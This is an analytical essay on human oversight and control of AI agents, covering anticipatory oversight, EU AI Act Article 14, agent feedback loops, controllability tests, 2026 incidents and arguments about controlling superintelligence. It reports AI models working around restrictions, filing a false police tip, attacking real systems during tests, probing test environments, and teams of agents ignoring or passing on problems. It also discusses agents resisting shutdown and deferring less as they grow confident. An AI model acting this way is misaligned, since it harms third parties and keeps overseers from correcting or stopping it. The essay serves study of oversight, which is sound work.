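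The alternative they propose is *anticipatory oversight*, which happens mostly before and after the agent acts. The head of the group, whom they call the principal, writes a "normative agenda" for the agent. It covers four things:

- the purposes of the work
- what the agent may and may not do
- the considerations it should weigh when no rule settles the matter
- the conditions under which it must stop and ask

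Afterwards she inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. Most of her effort therefore shifts to Sheridan's planning, teaching and learning, and she intervenes only in the cases that trigger a question.

Inspection can reveal patterns that no single action would show. Suppose that in one week the agent receives 10 meeting requests from students and 30 from other people, and declines 6 from each group. Each refusal has a good reason of its own, such as a slot that was already full. But the agent has declined 60 per cent of the students' requests and only 20 per cent of the others, because students tend to ask at short notice. The principal cares about supervising students but had not thought to write this down, and now that she has seen the pattern she can add it to the agenda.

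In this account, tracking mainly concerns distal reasons like that one. The agent tracks them if its behaviour changes when the agenda changes. Baum and colleagues require the technology to let the principal express reasons that have exceptions, to keep records she can realistically read, and to put her revisions into effect quickly. They also answer the worry about reasons that belong to nobody in particular. The agenda contains the reasons that apply to her as a supervisor of these students and a member of this university, so it is clear whose reasons the agent is tracking. This answer works only where some identifiable person has such a role.

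Baum and colleagues call their version of tracing "strict moral answerability". If the agent exposes a confidential draft in a way nobody could have foreseen, the principal still owes the collaborator an explanation, even if she did everything her role required. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can't answer for a harm they had no opportunity to respond to. Baum and colleagues reply that the principal had an earlier opportunity, when she took precautions against harms of that kind. If she has a complete justification or excuse, she is answerable but not to blame. If the technology failed to carry out a reasonable agenda, its provider must answer too.

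This ensures that an injured person has someone to turn to, but it does not give the principal more control. She can be answerable for a leak she could not have prevented, so having somebody answerable for an agent is weak evidence that anybody controls it. Baum and colleagues recognise a similar danger, that the agendas and inspection records could become "oversight theatre" that satisfies a regulator but changes nothing. They think present agents probably do not meet their three requirements. They conclude that people should postpone using a high-risk agent if effective oversight of it depends on those requirements. Their account covers a single principal and leaves groups of principals and agents that negotiate with one another to later work.

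### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It lists five things an overseer must be able to do, each of which can fail in practice.

| The overseer must be able to | What can make this ineffective |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The problem shows only across many actions |
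| Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Mistakes are too rare to hold anyone's attention |
| Interpret its output correctly | The overseer lacks the skill or the time |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The override is only advisory |
| Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | The signal comes too late |

The list in Article 14 is closer to supervisory control than to meaningful human control. It covers what the overseer can understand and do while the system is running, whereas tracking concerns how the system responds to reasons. It also includes the power to stop the system, which tracking and tracing do not guarantee. Article 14 and the tracing condition both involve understanding, but an overseer could have all five abilities and still believe that somebody else will answer for the result. Article 26 requires the organisation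 that uses a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence.

Baum and colleagues argue that anticipatory oversight is compatible with Article 14 and could help agents comply with it. They leave open whether using an agent that fails their requirements would break the law, because the measures Article 14 requires depend on a system's risk, autonomy and context. It is also unclear whether an organisation that writes an agenda for an agent thereby modifies the agent enough to take on a provider's legal duties.

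These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending regulation entered into force on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. A company that uses AI to rank job applicants therefore has until December 2027 to appoint a competent overseer.

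## How well do the two accounts describe control over today's AI agents?

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are still a year away, but companies already run AI agents on a large scale. In 2026, some of those agents did things nobody had asked for. Researchers have also begun to apply control theory directly to agents and the language models inside them. They treat the agents as controllers of files and websites, and the models as systems that people try to control.

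### The agent as a controller

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, argue that engineers have built agents by trial and error, without a theory of when a long-running agent stays on its task. They propose "agent cybernetics", which treats the agent as a feedback loop. The state of the loop at step *t* is the context *c*ₜ, the text that the language model is working from. The model chooses an action *a*ₜ, the surroundings return an observation *o*ₜ, and both help to form the next context:

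*c*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*c*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

When an agent repairs a program, for example, the action might be changing one line, and the observation might be an error message. Wang and colleagues match six classical ideas to parts of this loop, and each idea suggests a way agents can fail.

| Classical idea | What an agent needs | Failure without it |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Results that affect the next action | It sees a test fail and carries on with its old plan |
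| Requisite variety | Enough different actions, and enough internal distinctions to choose among them | It can only edit text, so it can't install a missing software package |
| Homeostasis | A way to hold to the original task | After hundreds of edits, it is only trying to pass the next test |
| The black box | Cheap tests of its surroundings before it relies on them | A website changes its layout and the agent can't recover |
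| Second-order cybernetics | A check on its own reasoning | It tries the same failed repair again and again |
| Channel capacity | A short, relevant context | Old errors and abandoned plans crowd out the instructions |

The theory also predicts that agents should be more cautious when feedback is poor. A programming agent learns at once whether a test has passed, but a research agent may wait a long time for evidence about a hypothesis. Caution also depends on what an action can destroy. Wang and colleagues would let an agent run commands that only read files, require more confidence for commands it can undo, and require a person's approval for destructive ones, however confident the agent is.

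They think the part most often missing is an agent's check on its own reasoning, and that it would be easy to add. A simple program could measure the variety of an agent's recent actions. If a research agent's last eight searches all differ, their entropy is 3 bits. If seven are the same, the entropy is about 0.54 bits, and the program can prompt the agent to try something else.

This is a position paper with no experiments, and engineers had already seen many of the failures it predicts. Its version of requisite variety is also too strict, because an agent must match the variety of its whole environment, whereas Ashby required only enough variety to keep the outcome acceptable.

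Wang and colleagues warned in May that an agent without suitable commands might resort to dangerous workarounds, and later events fit that warning. In October, Anthropic reported a series of unintended actions by its Claude models and said that most were forms of "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping (quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). But a good controller also persists when something pushes it away from its goal. Unless the goal includes the restriction, the loop corrects for a prohibition as it would for any other disturbance, so holding the agent more firmly to its task could make the problem worse. Wang and colleagues do put safety ahead of performance, but that priority is their own choice and doesn't follow from the mathematics of the loop.

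### Can people steer a language model wherever they want?

People who write prompts usually assume that some prompt will get the result they want. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GenCtrl* by treating a conversation as a control process. The opening of the conversation is the starting state, the user's messages are the control inputs, and a measuring program turns each reply into a numerical value. A value is *reachable* from an opening if some sequence of messages leads to it. Cheng and colleagues call it *controllable* if it is reachable from at least 90 per cent of openings.

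Nobody can work out these sets from a language model's equations, so the researchers estimate them by sampling. They divide the scale into *N* bins. If a reply has at least a probability *p* of landing in a given bin, the chance of missing that bin in *m* tries is at most (1 − *p*)^*m*. The chance of missing at least one of *N* such bins is therefore at most *N*(1 − *p*)^*m*, a bound that can be calculated without knowing how the model works. With 10 bins and *p* = 0.05, 104 tries bring the bound below 5 per cent.

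In the main test, a user asks for a story with a certain level of formality, on a scale from 0 to 1. A separate neural network scores the story, and the user's next message gives the model the requested score and the actual one. Cheng and colleagues ran five turns with each of three small models with 3 or 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

None of the three models, Gemma3-4B, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, could cover the full range of formality when the user gave no examples. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) report in *Controllable AI* that Gemma3-4B covered barely half of it. When the first message included five examples, Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-4B covered the full range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still did not. The models also tended to overshoot. When told that its story was too formal, a model might write one that was much too informal, even though it had been given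 both the requested formality and the story's measured formality.

Success at one task did little to predict success at another. When asked for a sentence with a given average word length between 2 and 10 letters, Gemma3-4B covered 61 per cent of the range and Qwen3-4B only 7 per cent. Qwen3-4B often produced stock sentences about a cat on a mat or a quick brown fox.

Among Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, larger models covered more of the formality scale. But even the largest missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, only a little better than choosing scores at random, which would miss by about 0.33.

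Control in the ordinary sense also requires more than coverage. The formal definition requires only that some input lead to each result, but a user also needs to know which input that is. Two image generators passed the formal test because they could produce every level of colour saturation, but the correlation between the level requested and the level produced was below 0.1, so someone who asked for a pale picture could not rely on getting one.

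The guarantees hold only for the openings, messages and measuring program used in each test. Amo Alonso and Pavone write that no permitted sequence of messages could push Gemma3-4B into the part of the range it missed. This holds only for the kind of message tested, because the same model covered the whole range once it had examples. The tests also used small chat models and harmless tasks, so they provide little evidence about a large agent that uses tools and pursues a goal over hundreds of steps, although the method could in principle apply to one.

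### Correcting a model from the inside

Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a language model in use as four nested processes. The innermost combines the tokens (words or parts of words) within one layer of the network. The second passes the result through successive layers, and the third repeats this to build a reply token by token. The outermost is the exchange of messages and actions with the world. Each outer step can happen only after the inner processes finish.

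The outermost process is the hardest to control, because a user can only send messages and watch what comes back. By the time the user can respond, the model has already replied or acted. Amo Alonso and Pavone therefore think control at this level should be the last line of defence.

An engineer with access to the model's internals can put a feedback loop inside the model. A sensor estimates some feature of the text, such as how negative it is, from the numbers passing between layers. Suppose for simplicity that there are only two such numbers, *x* and *y*, and that the sensor reads 3*x* + 4*y*. If *x* is 0.1 and *y* is 0.15, the reading is 0.9. If the highest acceptable reading is 0.6, the controller makes the smallest change that lowers the reading to 0.6, which is to subtract 0.036 from *x* and 0.048 from *y*. If the reading is already acceptable, the controller does nothing.

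Loops of this kind made one language model's text less negative without making it sound less natural, and slowed a simulated robot without lowering its success rate. But the method depends on having a sensor for the right thing. Researchers can collect plenty of examples of negative text, but it is probably much harder to build a sensor that detects when an agent is about to treat a prohibition as an obstacle.

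### Eighty-one days, thirty minutes and thirty-five seconds

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days later. The police, who had not known about the tip, found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

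In the feedback account, this is a sensing delay. No correction can begin until someone detects the error, so for most of those 81 days it made no difference how quickly Anthropic could have stopped the model. The spam marking limited the damage whether or not anyone knew that an AI agent was involved, much as thick walls protect a room from weather that the thermostat never detects.

Other delays come after an alert. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that in August, OpenAI adopted a rule that staff must halt a flagged process if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also has a central system for stopping jobs on its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

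If both rules apply to the same job, an agent could keep working for up to 30 minutes and 35 seconds after an alert. At one action every five seconds, that is 360 actions before the decision and 7 after it, so reviewing alerts faster would achieve much more than cutting the 35 seconds to zero. Both rules have a sensible default, since a process stops if nobody clears the alert in time, and output stops if Control Room itself fails.

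OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes other safeguards besides stopping: containing models during research, monitoring them closely when staff use them, and protecting against misuse after release.

A loop can also fail because the controller has false information. In an earlier group of incidents, Anthropic's models acted against real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the company's explanation, quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the test instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the internet.

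Giving the model correct information, the obvious fix, did not work well when Anthropic tried it. Researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. Anthropic also notes that the models never departed from the exercises they were given and sometimes tried to stop the task.

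Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, offer a way to separate the two faults. They describe people and AI systems as coupled loops that share a task, with each side supplying information the other lacks. In emergency care, for example, a program might predict what a patient needs from health data, while staff know that the patient will need an interpreter. The two sides' goals must also be compatible on important points. In the cybersecurity tests, people supplied false information, but the edited transcript suggests that the goals conflicted too. Anthropic wanted the AI model to solve the exercise without harming outsiders, but the AI model gave more weight to solving it. Schrills and Franke present their work as a design framework that still needs testing.

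According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company later added a classifier that monitors for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This removes the delay only for attempts the classifier recognises.

### Who could stop what?

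The feedback account explains what information was missing in the cybersecurity tests but not who should have supplied it. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the internet connection resulted from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, which had built the evaluations in all four cases. Someone who asked only why the model misread its situation might rewrite its instructions without looking for a check that each company had left to the other. Asking how the companies had divided the work would lead them to look for one.

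The events of 2026 also show how unevenly people and organisations share the power to stop an AI system.

| Who | What they could stop | How |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research staff | A running job's output | A halt order |
| Anthropic's test staff | An action the classifier recognises | Automatic blocking, with an alert to a person |
| The US Commerce Department | Access to two Anthropic models | A legal order to the company |
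| The Philadelphia police | A false tip, but not the agent that sent it | Screening of incoming tips |

Amo Alonso and Pavone note that in June the Commerce Department ordered the company to disable two leading models after evidence of a possible jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. The models were unavailable from 12 June to 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) identifies export controls as the power the department used. An executive order in June had called only for a voluntary arrangement and had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the Lawfare analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

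By engineering standards, this control was crude. For 19 days it had only two settings, on and off, and it cut off harmless users along with dangerous ones. The department also had to act through Anthropic rather than on the models directly, so the order depended on the company being able and willing to carry it out. But a diagram of the feedback loop would not explain why a trade department had this power while the Philadelphia police did not. The department had it because of export law and because Anthropic is an American company.

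Companies also promise to stop development themselves. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to "halt further development" of a model that reaches a critical level of risk until it has specified adequate safeguards. The European Union's AI Act requires leading developers to adopt a policy of this kind, but OpenAI's commitment is voluntary. In July, some AI safety experts thought the company's models might already have reached the critical level. OpenAI sets that threshold, measures whether a model has reached it, and decides whether to stop. This feedback loop could still work well, but outsiders would have little power to correct it if it didn't.

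### Why a team can be less safe than one agent

Wang and colleagues recommend teams of agents as a form of redundancy. Several agents together have more variety than any one of them, and a second agent can notice mistakes that the first can't.

Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why teams of AI agents can behave less safely than a single agent. They compared the two on software and consulting tasks and traced much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams did less checking and were more likely to ignore a problem or pass it on.

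This can outweigh the benefit of extra agents. Suppose an agent working alone checks a risky change 80 per cent of the time, while each agent in a team of three checks only 30 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the three checks is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, which is lower than the single agent's 80 per cent even though the team has more capacity to check.

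Group chats and mutual critique did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did, and so did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification. More communication was therefore not enough without clearly assigned responsibility. This supports the socio-technical account, which focuses on roles, but it doesn't mean that AI agents have the same motives as people. The longwall miners also blamed other shifts for bad work, but they had resentments and a pay system. Their best-known remedy was to manage themselves without an appointed lead.

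The feedback account can also explain the result, but only after someone has found it. A team with no safety lead has several sensors but may have no controller that must respond to them. Counting the team's possible responses would not have revealed this problem, because the law of requisite variety covers what a regulator can do, not whether it will do it.

### Can one audit regulate an agent?

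An audit examines a system at one point in time, but an agent chooses new sequences of actions each time it runs. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) applies the law of requisite variety to this mismatch. If an audit is the only form of oversight, it happens once while a group of agents keeps generating new behaviour, so it can't supply a new response to each new problem. Janssen calls this "an application, not an information-theoretic proof".

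The caution is justified because Janssen applies the law without counting disturbances or responses. An audit may also lead to a lasting restriction that prevents many future behaviours. For instance, if an auditor has a company remove an agent's access to the company's payment system, the agent can't misuse that system in any of the ways it might later devise.

Continuous records don't solve the problem by themselves either. Janssen imagines a firm where one agent is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal and another is allowed to message the trading desk, but information from the documents must not pass through the two agents to the traders. A log that lists only actions, times and permissions can't show whether this happened. It would also have to identify which documents were confidential and which messages drew on them. The same kind of log of the Philadelphia incident would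 show that an agent had submitted a form, but not that the form was a false statement to the police.

Janssen plans to test this with three panels of experts. One will get a plain log, another will also see where information came from, and the third will get records that include legal categories as well. If the first panel does as well as the third on questions about how events are related, the theory is wrong or trivial for such cases. Janssen has not yet reported any results.

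Some developers are moving towards repeated checks. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) on their most advanced models. OpenAI describes full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

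A single inspection can still be useful when safety depends on one fixed condition. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests were supposed to have no internet connection, and someone who checked the connection beforehand could have found the mistake without predicting what Claude would do. The check would have stayed valid only until somebody changed the set-up.

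## Can people control an agent more capable than they are?

Companies can fix late alerts and unclear duties, but it is less clear what they could do about an agent that plans better than everyone who supervises it. In 1951 Alan Turing predicted that machines would soon outstrip people's "feeble powers", would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control". Anthony Aguirre quotes the passage in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) to support his plea to governments not to let anyone build such machines.

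### A program that beat its author

Turing's prediction left open how a machine could outdo its makers. Norbert Wiener found an example in a draughts (checkers) program that Arthur Samuel had written at IBM. Samuel reported that after 8 or 10 hours of machine time, it had learned to play better than he could. He had given it only the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter, without specifying how much each one mattered or even whether it helped or harmed.

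Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc.* explains how a game-playing program that learns works. The program scores every legal move on features such as command of the board, mobility and number of pieces, and plays the move with the highest total. Suppose the weights on those three features are 9, 4 and 4. A move that rates 2, 1 and 3 gets 34 points and beats a move that rates 3, 0 and 1, which gets 31. After a run of games, the program works out which weights would have best fitted its wins, and changes them to 10, 3 and 2. The first move now gets 29 points and the second 32, so the program plays differently in the same position. A trick that used to beat it can stop working, although nobody chose the new weights.

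To learn a game, a machine needs known moves and a clear test of success. Wiener contrasts draughts, which has both, with the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the balls are hedgehogs that unroll themselves and the Queen keeps changing the rules. Nobody could learn to win that game, because winning has no meaning in it. But he thought people could turn war and business into games with definite rules, and a machine might then learn to win by a badly chosen measure. It could win a war game on points with a policy that would destroy the country it was meant to defend.

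A person can lose a game to a machine and still control it. Samuel's draughts program beat him, though after some instruction and practice he started winning again. He could switch the computer off whenever he liked, and no legal move in draughts would have stopped him. An agent that can send messages, spend money and write software can do much more, and some of its actions might affect whether people can switch it off.

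### Objecting too late

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the belief that people can always interfere with a machine because people made it. He accepted that we can probably understand any machine eventually, but he worried that we might understand it too late to act, like a driver who reacts too slowly to avoid a wall.

Overseers need timely feedback as well as the power to act. Wiener compared the overseer of a fast machine to a patient who has working muscles but can't feel where their legs are. The owner of an automated bottle factory might set it to produce as much as possible and not realize he should have stopped it until six months later, when unsaleable bottles have bankrupted him. Wiener concluded that if we can't interfere in time, we had better be sure that the machine's purpose is "the purpose which we really desire".

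This warning is that people need to get the goal right if their feedback is slow. It leaves open whether they could speed up the feedback or slow down the machine.

### Is control impossible in principle?

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that people can't fully control advanced AI. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because anyone who could control that could presumably control less capable systems. He also criticizes researchers for assuming, without proof, that the problem has a solution.

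Yampolskiy draws partly on control theory, reading results such as Ashby's law of requisite variety as showing that a controller must be at least as smart as what it controls. Aguirre uses the same law to argue that a controller needs as many "knobs and dials" as the controlled system has degrees of freedom. Both readings are too strong, because the law is about the number of responses available to the controller, not its intelligence, and the controller only needs to keep the outcome acceptable. Prisons hold some people who are cleverer than their guards because a wall gives nearly every escape plan the same result, though a few prisoners escape with plans the builders never thought of.

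Other arguments come from the theory of computation. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop. Later results extended this to almost any question about what programs do, including whether they are safe. But a timer that cuts the power after an hour will stop every program on the machine, including those whose behaviour nobody can predict. The theorems also rule out only a method that works for every program. Particular programs can be easy to check, and Yampolskiy himself says that a noughts-and-crosses program is fully controllable.

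Yampolskiy also offers a paradox in which someone orders an AI system to disobey. The system can't obey, since obeying the order would mean disobeying it. This proves that no system can obey every conceivable order, but the same is true of soldiers, and armies can still function.

These theorems rule out perfect prediction and perfect obedience, which ordinary control has never required. Yampolskiy answers that anything less than perfection is inadequate when humanity's survival is at stake, because there is "no such thing as partial safety". He is right that small risks add up. A system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each day has a 31 per cent chance of causing one within a year. But if the daily chance is 1 in a million, the risk is about 0.04 per cent over a year and 3.6 per cent over a century. That might still be unacceptable, but it is safer, so partial safety is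 possible even when the loss would be total.

Yampolskiy quotes a warning against his own conclusion. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that a claim of impossibility covers every design anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample defeats it. Yudkowsky also distinguishes a proof of impossibility from "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy aims for a proof, but for the kinds of control people want, his evidence seems closer to not seeing a way. Aguirre comes close to conceding this when he writes that the impossibility of controlling a superintelligence "approaches a mathematical fact" and explains in a note that the formal results are less thorough and less well checked than those of pure mathematics.

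### Aguirre's three arguments

Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025) relies less on theorems. It defines meaningful human control as people's ability to comprehend the system, modify its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Aguirre then gives three arguments, each based on a different premise, that people could not have this control over a superintelligence.

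| Argument | Premise | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Control puts people in conflict with an opponent that is faster and better at strategy | The agent's aims clash with those of its controllers | The agent has compatible aims, or doesn't mind being stopped |
| Even with perfectly aligned aims, people couldn't keep up with the agent's speed and depth of thought | Control requires people to follow the work | People can keep control by setting limits and judging results |
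| Races, pressure to delegate and the spread of AI systems undermine any controls | No authority can hold the competitors to common rules | Regulation or a treaty works |

The five properties are a demanding standard. An airline's owners can ground the fleet even though they can't comprehend much of what its engineers do. If control requires detailed comprehension, few owners control what they own. The second argument is harder to make if it is enough to know roughly what a system does and when to stop it.

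The first argument is strong if its premise is true. An agent that wanted to stay switched on, and could out-plan everyone who wanted it off, would probably succeed, much as the stronger of two heating units with different target temperatures determines how warm a room gets. Aguirre thinks the premise is likely because power and survival help with almost any goal. A company that wants only profit may still seek political influence, and a system told to reduce pollution could likewise benefit from gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. This gives a reason to expect conflict but doesn't prove it will occur, because how far an agent pursues power and survival depends on its other goals.

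### A chief executive in slow motion

Aguirre illustrates the second argument with a human chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the company's speed. During one eight-hour night, the staff get through 400 hours of work, or ten ordinary working weeks. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, finds the analogy persuasive and adds that well-meaning staff would work around an executive who was hardly ever available, and would gradually take over the decisions.

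The executive could instead make the company wait. Suppose each decision takes her an hour and the staff must stop until she has made it. If they need one decision for every 500 hours of their own work, they work for ten of her hours, wait for one, and still run at about 45 times her speed. If they need one for every 5 hours of work, they wait most of the time and run at only about 4.5 times her speed. Her control therefore depends on whether a few decisions are enough and whether the staff really stop, rather than on matching their pace.

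A company that waits would also lose to a rival that didn't, so in practice the argument from speed depends heavily on the argument from competition. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which takes no position on how likely a loss of control is, argues that a race between states would shift resources from control research to making systems more capable. It adds that existing control methods may not work on systems many times more powerful, and that a race would leave little time to develop new ones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) agrees that racing encourages developers to cut corners, but notes that regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom, though this is harder when the competitors are in different countries. Aguirre's third argument is therefore a forecast about politics, and it could prove false if the people it describes act differently.

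### Owners, patients and voters

People regularly direct others who know far more than they do. Patients choose surgeons, shareholders dismiss chief executives, and voters remove ministers whose jobs most of them could not do. They direct these experts without predicting their decisions, by setting limits, looking at results and replacing those who do badly, and the experts work with that in mind.

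Wiener was less confident about such arrangements. He suggested that many clever Greek slaves must have dominated less intelligent Roman masters, because people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, and can't have both completely. Company owners have similar trouble. Enron's executives hid the company's debts until 2001, and the shareholders' power to dismiss them was of little use while the accounts looked good.

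The principal-agent problem in economics is how to get someone with different interests to act on your behalf. Joshua Gans, whom Yampolskiy quotes, treats the control of superintelligence as an extreme version of it. Gans argues that a control problem arises when an AI system meets three conditions: its interests differ from those of whoever switched it on, it has more power than they do, and it seeks more resources than are held by them and everyone no more powerful than they are. An agent content with a small budget would therefore not pose this problem. Gans adds that an AI system would face the same problem if it switched on a more powerful one. That might deter it from building a successor, so the endlessly self-improving system in Yampolskiy's worst case may be less likely than it seems.

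The examples of owners and voters show that less capable people can sometimes control more capable ones, but not how large the difference in ability can be. A surgeon is better than her patients at surgery, whereas an AI system might also be better than its users at accounting, persuasion and computer security. Patients can also get a second opinion from a surgeon who trained elsewhere, but two AI advisers may be copies of one model and make the same mistake or withhold the same information.

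Removing an AI agent from power also differs from removing a president. A defeated president leaves office partly because soldiers, judges and officials, whose abilities are much like his own, would refuse orders to keep him there. Coups happen when a ruler or the ruler's opponents can get round the people who enforce the rules. If AI agents ran the payments, communications and computers that a government needed to shut one of them down, the government would need those agents' cooperation.

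At the other extreme, Aguirre compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. The company could write "do what the fern wants" into its bylaws without giving the fern any control. The comparison leaves out that people, unlike ferns, can notice when the company ignores them, ask a rival company for advice or refuse to sign a contract. The two sides disagree about how much these abilities would help against a much more capable agent.

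### Agents that share people's aims, or defer to them

One proposed solution is to give the agent the same goals as its controllers, so that they don't have to outwit it. Yampolskiy distinguishes this "motivational" control from "capability" control, which restricts what a system can do, and reports general agreement that such restrictions are at best temporary.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell and others have proposed making agents uncertain about what people want, so that the agents have a reason to let people stop them. Suppose an agent thinks its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If the user can veto the plan and judges correctly nine times in ten, asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 4.6, so asking is better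 by the user's own standard.

This reason weakens as the agent becomes more confident. If it is 99 per cent sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 9.7 and asking only about 8.9, because the user will sometimes veto a good plan by mistake. A very capable agent might often be that sure. This does little harm if the agent is right, but if it has misunderstood what the user wants, it will stop deferring when the user most needs it to.

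An agent could instead defer no matter how confident it is. Aguirre accepts that a completely obedient system is conceivable but says that nobody knows how to build one. He also doubts the plan of using each generation of AI to align the next. In his analogy, a six-year-old charmed by a fern looks after it and writes instructions for a slightly older child, and so on up to the head of General Motors. He argues that, whatever the instructions, the company will end up helping the fern about as much as its leaders happen to care about children and ferns. This is a good objection to relying on instructions alone, but it is weaker if each generation can test its successor's behaviour before handing over, which a six-year-old could hardly do.

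### Programs that people can check

In *A Soft Landing into the Singularity*, Rivelli (2025) proposes never letting advanced AI control systems directly. He observes that hospitals and airlines adopted checklists because human judgement is unreliable, so it would be odd to hand the same systems to language models, which are also probabilistic. Under his "mediated control", the AI designs ordinary programs with fixed rules. People examine the programs and decide whether to use them, ideally through elected bodies or a referendum, and conventional computers then run them.

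An AI system that directly ran the gates of a dam above a town, for example, could respond to each storm in a way nobody had foreseen. Under Rivelli's scheme, the system would instead write a rule for opening the gates based on the water level, the forecast and the state of the river downstream. Engineers could test the rule against fifty years of records before the town voted on it.

The scheme depends on checking being easier than designing, which is sometimes true. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 is right. Rivelli tries to make programs easy to check too. The AI system must write each program in separate modules and explain each module and how it fits into the whole. The program must also undergo tests and, for its most critical parts, mathematical proof. Monitors would then watch the program as it runs, because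 even a simple rule can behave in ways that nobody can discover without running it.

These conditions may be hard to meet for large programs. At 200 lines an hour, a million lines would take one reviewer 5,000 hours. Fifty reviewers could finish in 100 hours each, but none of them would have read the whole program. Rivelli would let them ask the AI system to explain the parts they find overwhelming, but their check would then depend on the system they are checking. Extra monitors can also add to the difficulty. Liu and Xu describe a "control paradox" in which added safeguards make a system more complex and so harder to control. Safeguards in connected systems can also conflict.

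Rivelli admits that nothing can guarantee safety against an AI system that sets out to deceive. He would reduce the danger by training it mainly on science and engineering, and by giving it no say in whether people use its programs. He also recognises that fixed rules may be too rigid for problems such as climate change or the world economy.

He seems to put too much weight on fixed rules. Wiener's bottle factory could follow fixed rules perfectly and still bankrupt its owner, and a mathematical proof shows only that a program meets its specification. The more valuable part of the proposal is the pause between design and use, when people can test a system before it acts. Aguirre is pessimistic, but he allows for a similar approach. He thinks controlled superintelligence might be possible through formally verified systems whose abilities people expand gradually and with extreme care, though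 he says developers would have to reverse nearly all their present priorities. Until then, he wants them to build tools that lack at least one of high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence.

### What evidence would separate the positions?

Researchers could measure how control changes as the gap in ability between agents and their overseers grows. They could instruct agents to hide faults in their work and pair those agents with progressively weaker overseers. If overseers caught 95 per cent of the faults when the gap was small and 90 per cent when it was large, that would count against the claim that control collapses. A fall from 95 to 10 per cent would support it, particularly if better tools and more time didn't help.

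The same method would test Rivelli's proposal. Reviewers could look for planted faults in AI-written programs, with and without the AI system's explanations. If the explanations helped even when the system was trying to mislead, his scheme would look much stronger. To assess the argument from speed, researchers could measure how many decisions an agent must refer to people before the results are acceptable. To assess the argument from competition, they could count how many developers still require human approval after a rival has dropped it.

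Researchers would learn more from failures in these tests than from successes. An agent that defeats its overseers has shown that it can, but one that behaves well may have good aims, be too weak to misbehave, or have recognised the test. Repeated successes would still matter if the agents had a real opportunity to cheat and researchers could find out why they didn't by some means other than asking them.

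## What is control over AI for, and what is lost without it?

Even complete control of an AI agent doesn't guarantee that people get what they want, and they might get it from an agent they can't control. Official definitions of "loss of control" concern the AI system itself, but some researchers think it matters more whether people can still decide what they want and get it.

### Losing control of the system

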